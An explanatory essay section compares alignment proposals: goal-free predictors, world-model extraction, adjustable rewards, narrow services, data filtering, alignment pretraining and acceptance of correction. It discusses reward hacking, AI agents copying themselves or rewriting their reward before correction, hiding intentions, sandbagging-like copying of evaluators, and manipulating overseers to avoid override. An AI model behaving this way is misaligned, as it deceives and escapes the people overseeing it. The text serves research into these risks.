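Developers cannot rely on capable systems having good goals, so they need some way to direct or correct these systems. Wentworth's plan was to find a trained network's goal and overwrite it. Other proposals are to build a system without goals, borrow an agent's knowledge, adjust its reward, restrict what it learns or shape its motives early. Entanglement between goals and abilities would make most of these plans harder, but the plan to restrict what a system learns depends on that entanglement.

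### Predictors without goals

In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed the Scientist AI, a system that would predict events without trying to influence them. The proposal assumes that understanding, however deep, can be separated from preferences about how the world unfolds, as Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues state in *The Scientist AI*.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) formally describes the central component, the Predictor, which takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Its training objective pushes it towards the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from prior assumptions and a fixed body of data.

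Much of that data comes from people with their own goals, and a language model that learns to continue their text may pick up those goals. The designers therefore want to label each source before training. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company saying that its product is safe. The data would record only that the company said so, and the Predictor would have to estimate separately whether the product is safe. The company's wish to sell would be one possible explanation for the statement, and training would not reward the Predictor for talking like the company.

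The designers also require consequence-invariant training, in which developers never reward or select a Predictor for what happens after people read its answers. Suppose a forecast that a bank will fail could start a run on the bank. The Predictor can estimate the chance of a run if a newspaper prints the forecast, but developers don't reward it for making the forecast come true. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to develop the design, contrasts this in *The Case for Scientist AI* with training an assistant to please its users, which in effect trains it to care about the consequences of its answers.

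Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a number that moves one step left or right at a time, partly in response to the published forecast. To steer the number to 5, a Predictor would have to push it right from both 3 and −3. But if the prior assumptions treat left and right alike, a consequence-invariant Predictor must give mirror-image forecasts in mirror-image positions. If it pushes right from 3, it must push left from −3, which keeps it from steering to 5. It could still steer to 0, which is its own mirror image. The designers also impose this symmetry only on the training process, because a Predictor will almost certainly lack it when training begins and can break it later through lopsided errors.

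Any actions would come from separate code that people can inspect. This code might propose a software patch and query the Predictor about what harm the patch could do. The code would withhold an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by a limit α or more. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). If the harm has a 1% chance when the answer is withheld and a 2% chance when it is released, the log-odds rise by about 0.70, so the code would withhold the answer if α were 0.5.

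This is close to the corridor robot with a planner, since people can rewrite the rule without changing the world model. However, the safety case requires training to include enough questions about the specified harm. If developers think of a new harm after training, the Predictor may be less accurate about it, and they may have to retrain it.

The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of the harm too far even with these checks in place:

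chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

Bengio and colleagues define R by sorting randomly initialised Predictors into bands by their score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band, and C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that a trained Predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

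Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers about risk. They expect C to be small because training never rewards such answers for their effects. They measure neither quantity. Entanglement matters mainly through C. To predict people well, for example, a Predictor might develop a planner that models how people pursue goals. If the same planner tended to steer the Predictor's own answers, training for accuracy would also favour dangerous Predictors. The theorem allows for accidental links of this kind, but gives a reassuring limit only if they are weak.

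LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. So far this is a claim about a design, and Bengio and colleagues specify its labelling procedure only as a list of requirements. In July 2026, LawZero was still proposing experiments to test its assumptions. The theorem also does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or any agents that people build on top of the Predictor.

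The essay *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that the plan doesn't adequately address the consequences of success. One likely consequence is that anyone who obtained an accurate Predictor could turn it into a capable agent by adding their own scoring rule. A clean separation between knowledge and goals would make this easier.

Predictors might also become less capable than agents. Consequence-invariant training uses a fixed set of data, so observations made after release can be used only in a later training run. If Silver is right that the most capable systems will have to learn from their own actions, this is a serious handicap.

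### Extracting an agent's knowledge to check its plans

Developers who already have a capable agent might be able to use its knowledge without trusting its goals. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting a world model from the agent's choices and using it to make agents safer. Several safety proposals need an accurate model to check whether a plan is safe, and people may be unable to build one for the complicated settings where advanced agents work. According to the world-model theorem, an agent that can achieve many long sequences of goals must already have such a model. Richens and colleagues think problems such as reward hacking also become important in these long tasks.

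The suggestion assumes that an agent's behaviour can reveal its knowledge separately from its goals. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on a related approach, training a system to report its beliefs honestly. The limit concerns latent facts, which the people asking the questions can't observe. Because they can't check answers about these facts, they can't directly reward the true ones.

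Suppose an agent learns to judge whether computer programs are correct, and an engineer marks every training example accurately. The questions "Is this program correct?" and "Would the engineer call it correct?" then have the same answer throughout training, just as the dock and the lamp were always in the same place in the corridor. The answers differ when a program has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. An agent that had learned to predict the engineer's judgment would call that program correct, even if it knew about the bug.

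Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator makes predictable mistakes in training, every fully capable agent will learn to copy the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training might produce either an honest agent or one that copies the evaluator. Even perfectly accurate feedback on behaviour cannot guarantee an honest agent.

The proof assumes that the training method does not favour any agent over another that performs equally well. Real training methods have biases, and some might make honest agents more likely. The theorem rules out a guarantee that training will succeed, but it doesn't establish how often training would go wrong. Developers could improve their chances with interpretability tools, which would give them evidence about how an agent reaches its answers.

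The theorem does not rule out Richens and colleagues' procedure, which infers probabilities from the agent's choices rather than asking for its beliefs. But the procedure could fail in a similar way. Suppose developers train a robot to open a door and judge its success by a camera. The robot may learn to make the camera show an open door. The procedure would then infer how often the camera shows an open door, which could differ from how often the door opens if the camera sometimes sticks. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that the agent is competent at goals about the door itself, but developers can check that assumption only when they have a reliable view of the door.

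Entanglement creates a further difficulty because people who check a plan usually want to know its side effects, which the agent may never have needed to learn about. For example, a cleaning robot could have an excellent model of grease but no information about which fumes are dangerous to a parrot. Someone who used the extracted model to check a plan could then approve one that would kill the bird.

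Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to systems without goals, such as the Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues accept that they haven't fully solved the problem. Their Predictor would have to break its reasoning into explicit statements and give each one a probability. When the data contain a claim, one of these statements must be that the claim is true. They assume that facts about the world will explain the data more compactly than a separate account of what each person would say. If they are right, training would favour the facts rather than be indifferent, and the impossibility theorem would not apply. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio described the more modest aim of a system that may withhold what it knows but won't lie.

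### Correcting the reward as the system learns

Silver and Sutton's 2025 chapter "Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues for agents that have goals and learn mostly from the results of their own actions. It suggests that users could direct these agents by adjusting the agents' reward.

A neural network would compute a reward from the user's request and from measurements of the world. If a user asked to get fitter, for instance, the reward might combine her heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The network would change which measurements it used and how it weighted them according to how satisfied she was, so a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of independent learning. On a podcast, Silver said that such a system would change course if its paperclip production began to distress people. He added that he did not claim to have the answers and that the idea needed an enormous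 amount of research.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on reinforcement-learning agents, thinks the plan would fail. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he points out that an agent could earn the fitness reward by strapping the user's step counter to a paint shaker, or by forcing her to exercise. If the reward includes her feedback, the agent could pressure her into giving good feedback. A network that chooses among many possible rewards doesn't help if they are all dangerous.

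Byrnes also argues that corrections can come too late. A planning agent uses its learned value function to judge a plan before acting, and the reward corrects that function only afterwards. By then, the agent may have copied itself to another computer or rewritten its own reward. People similarly avoid an addictive drug, even though it would be very rewarding, because they don't want to become addicts. An alcoholic may even take medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which in effect edits the reward to agree with the value function. An agent that edits its reward in this way is no longer guided by it as the designer intended.

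At present, developers can stop an agent that misbehaves, change its reward and try again. Byrnes expects this to work for quite a while, then fail when agents become good enough at planning to anticipate the correction. Such an agent could hide its intentions until nobody could change them.

Byrnes's claim that every reward of this kind is dangerous seems stronger than his examples support. In them, he assumes an agent that pursues its reward over a long period with few limits on its methods. He grants that rewards for short-term results might prevent the worst behaviour, but says that using them would mean giving up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. His point about timing is harder to answer, because it applies even if the corrected reward is perfect.

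Sutton replied on X to the essay, and Byrnes responded there. One commenter suggested that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway to build extremely capable systems, which would give them better tools for alignment. Byrnes expected companies to fix the visible dishonesty of 2025 models soon and without new ideas, but said he worried about more powerful agents. The problems with GPT-6.1 Astra a year later suggest that even visible dishonesty is harder to fix than he thought.

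The plan assumes that a new reward will change the agent's goal and leave its skills useful. How far this is true depends on the agent's design. An agent with a single value function would have to relearn its value estimates, but one with successor features could respond almost immediately to new weights on heart rate, sleep and steps. The user still couldn't direct it towards something these measurements don't record, such as leaving her evenings free.

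### Narrow services and filtered data

A bad goal is less dangerous in a system that knows little outside its job. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposed that people could get the benefits of advanced AI from a large collection of services, each with a limited task such as translating a document or designing a component. No system would need to be a general agent with long-term goals of its own.

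This works best if abilities stay tied to the task that produced them, so entanglement helps in this respect. Results on value-equivalent models show that a system can do its job perfectly with large gaps in its knowledge. A service that only has to achieve immediate results may not need information about how likely any event is. But training doesn't guarantee such gaps, especially in a large network. Many services also run on general language models that acquired broad knowledge in pre-training, and giving such a model a narrow job doesn't remove that knowledge.

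Developers can keep a model ignorant more directly by filtering its training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models and saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge through as many as 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or through a search tool.

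Filtering can also affect motives. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained a model of the same size after removing about 9% of its pre-training data, including most discussion of AI and stories about evil machines. They then gave it dilemmas with two possible actions. In one, an AI could make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The filtered model chose the misaligned action 31% of the time, compared with 45% for an unfiltered model. Random choices would be misaligned 50% of the time, so the unfiltered model may have had no clear preference in many of the dilemmas. After the same further training, the two models averaged 48% and 49% on seven tests of ability.

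Filtering works best for knowledge that appears in a small, recognisable part of the data. Developers can find most documents about dangerous viruses, but people plan and persuade each other in almost every kind of text. A filter that removed all examples of persuasion would leave little text to train on.

Narrow knowledge also makes mistakes about the goal harder to correct. Suppose a company trains a purchasing system from scratch to minimise costs. The system learns nothing about biology or computer security, which makes it safer. The company later discovers that its cheapest suppliers dump waste in rivers. A general system would probably know what pollution is and might need only a new instruction. The narrow system has no concept of pollution, so the company has to collect new data and repeat some of the training.

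Suppose the narrow system costs 100 to train and 60 to correct, while a general one costs 130 to train and 5 to correct. If p is the chance that the company will need to correct the system, the expected costs are 100 + 60p for the narrow system and 130 + 5p for the general one. The narrow system is cheaper unless p is above about 55%. For translation, p may be well below that, but a system that makes important decisions in a changing world could easily need several corrections. The calculation leaves out any harm done before the company notices the problem, which might be greater with the general system because it can do more.

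### Setting motives while abilities form

Developers would need fewer late corrections if they could give a model good motives early. Models seem to retain what they learn early. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites work by Ji and colleagues in which further fine-tuning quickly erased behaviour from earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour learned in pre-training was far more robust.

Tice and colleagues tried to use this by adding data as well as removing it. They generated articles, stories and other documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and acted well, and made these about 1% of the training text. Misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9% on one set of dilemmas, and from 40% to 6% on a second set for which the researchers had generated no documents. Documents about AI systems that behaved badly had a much smaller effect. With them, misaligned choices rose from 45%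 to 51% on the first set and stayed at 40% on the second.

The benefit persisted after all the models received the same fine-tuning to follow instructions and behave safely. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. But the model trained on bad examples also did better than the unfiltered one, which is hard to explain if early motives simply persist. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

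The good examples worked nearly as well when they were added late in training. Without the special prompt, the fine-tuned model made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time if the examples had been spread throughout its earlier training, and 15.2% of the time if they had appeared only in the last 1% or so. This suggests that a model's motives remain fairly easy to change after it has acquired most of its abilities, at least in models of this size.

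The documents reduced average ability by two to four percentage points. Tice and colleagues call this reduction minimal and say factual knowledge stayed largely consistent, but scores on a standard test of knowledge fell from 53% to 47% in the two models that received the documents late. They trained each model only once, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

The tests were also simple. A model that chooses the good action in a two-option question may only have learned how an AI usually behaves in such stories. It might act differently in a long task with real tools, which models this small can't carry out. Early training on good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment when the researchers later trained the models on narrowly harmful data.

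*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports harder tests of midtraining, a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning, on models of up to 110 billion parameters. During this stage, the models were trained on up to a billion tokens of documents about good behaviour. When the fine-tuning data were compatible with two motives, the documents could determine which one the model acquired in simple cases. In another test, the researchers wanted a model to follow several rules but demonstrated only some of them. The model learned a rule robustly only if it saw demonstrations of it during midtraining or fine-tuning, so describing good conduct was not enough. The researchers concluded that public evidence does not yet show that midtraining can solve the central difficulties of aligning powerful systems.

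Early training is also risky if its effects are hard to reverse. Tice and colleagues cite evidence that language models tend to return to behavior learned in pre-training when developers try to change that behavior. This tendency would make bad motives harder to correct, as well as protecting good ones from accidental damage.

### Accepting correction whatever the goal

Mistakes about a system's goal would matter much less if the system accepted correction whatever its goal was. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, explains why giving it a benevolent goal may not be enough. Suppose an agent expects to achieve X if nobody interferes, people override it with probability v, and each override costs it L on average. It can then expect to achieve

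X − vL.

If X is 100, v is 10% and L is 60, this comes to 94. If the agent could persuade its overseers to intervene only 2% of the time, the total would rise to 98.8. The agent gains from persuading them if doing so lowers the total by less than 4.8, and this holds for a wide range of goals.

An agent that wanted people to flourish would not kill them, since that would defeat its goal, but it might still manipulate the few people who can override it. Suppose its goal is the total welfare of 8 billion people, 1,000 of whom are overseers. Even if manipulation destroyed all the overseers' welfare, the total would fall by only about one part in 8 million. Some theories of welfare hold that being governed without accountability is bad for everyone, and an agent whose goal included such a theory would count a greater loss. A good goal might therefore protect human control, but only if it included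 the right theory of welfare.

The argument applies only to agents that see no benefit in correction. Clark calls such an agent's goal settled. An agent that is unsure what its goal should be could learn from an override, and one that is sure of its goal might still expect overseers to catch its mistakes. For example, suppose an override gains the agent 80 when it has made a mistake and costs it 20 when it hasn't. If a share e of overrides catch real mistakes, the average gain from an override is

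80e − 20(1 − e) = 100e − 20.

The agent benefits from accepting overrides if more than one in five catches a mistake. But as it becomes more competent, it will make fewer mistakes and may expect less benefit from being overridden. An agent that accepted correction only for this reason could therefore become less willing to be corrected as its abilities improved. This kind of entanglement would be dangerous, because people most need to be able to correct the most capable systems.

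Developers could try to base acceptance of correction on something that doesn't weaken as a system becomes more competent, such as lasting uncertainty about what people want. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes another approach, which is to give an agent incomplete preferences, so that for some pairs of outcomes it neither prefers one nor regards them as equally good. Clark accepts that such an agent falls outside the argument. He also says that researchers disagree about how common settled goals are, and that nobody has tested whether systems treat their own competence as settled.

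The proposals depend on different separations, and the evidence for each is still limited:

| Proposal | Separation it assumes | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | Accurate prediction doesn't bring goals with it | A formal argument that depends on unmeasured quantities |
| Extracting a world model | Behaviour can reveal knowledge separately from goals | A proof for idealised agents and a test with 20 states; no guarantee of honesty about latent facts |
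| Adjustable reward | A new reward changes the goal but leaves the skills useful | An outline with serious objections; related methods work in small environments |
| Narrow services | None between task and ability; it relies on their staying tied together | Mainly conceptual; large networks may learn more than their task requires |
| Filtered data | Developers can remove some knowledge and keep the rest | Good results in 6.9-billion-parameter models, which can still use information supplied later |
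| Early training in good motives | Developers can shape motives with little loss of ability | Large effects on simple tests at a cost of two to four points; mixed results on harder tests |
| Acceptance of correction | Deference doesn't depend on the goal or on competence | A theoretical argument that many goals create pressure against it |
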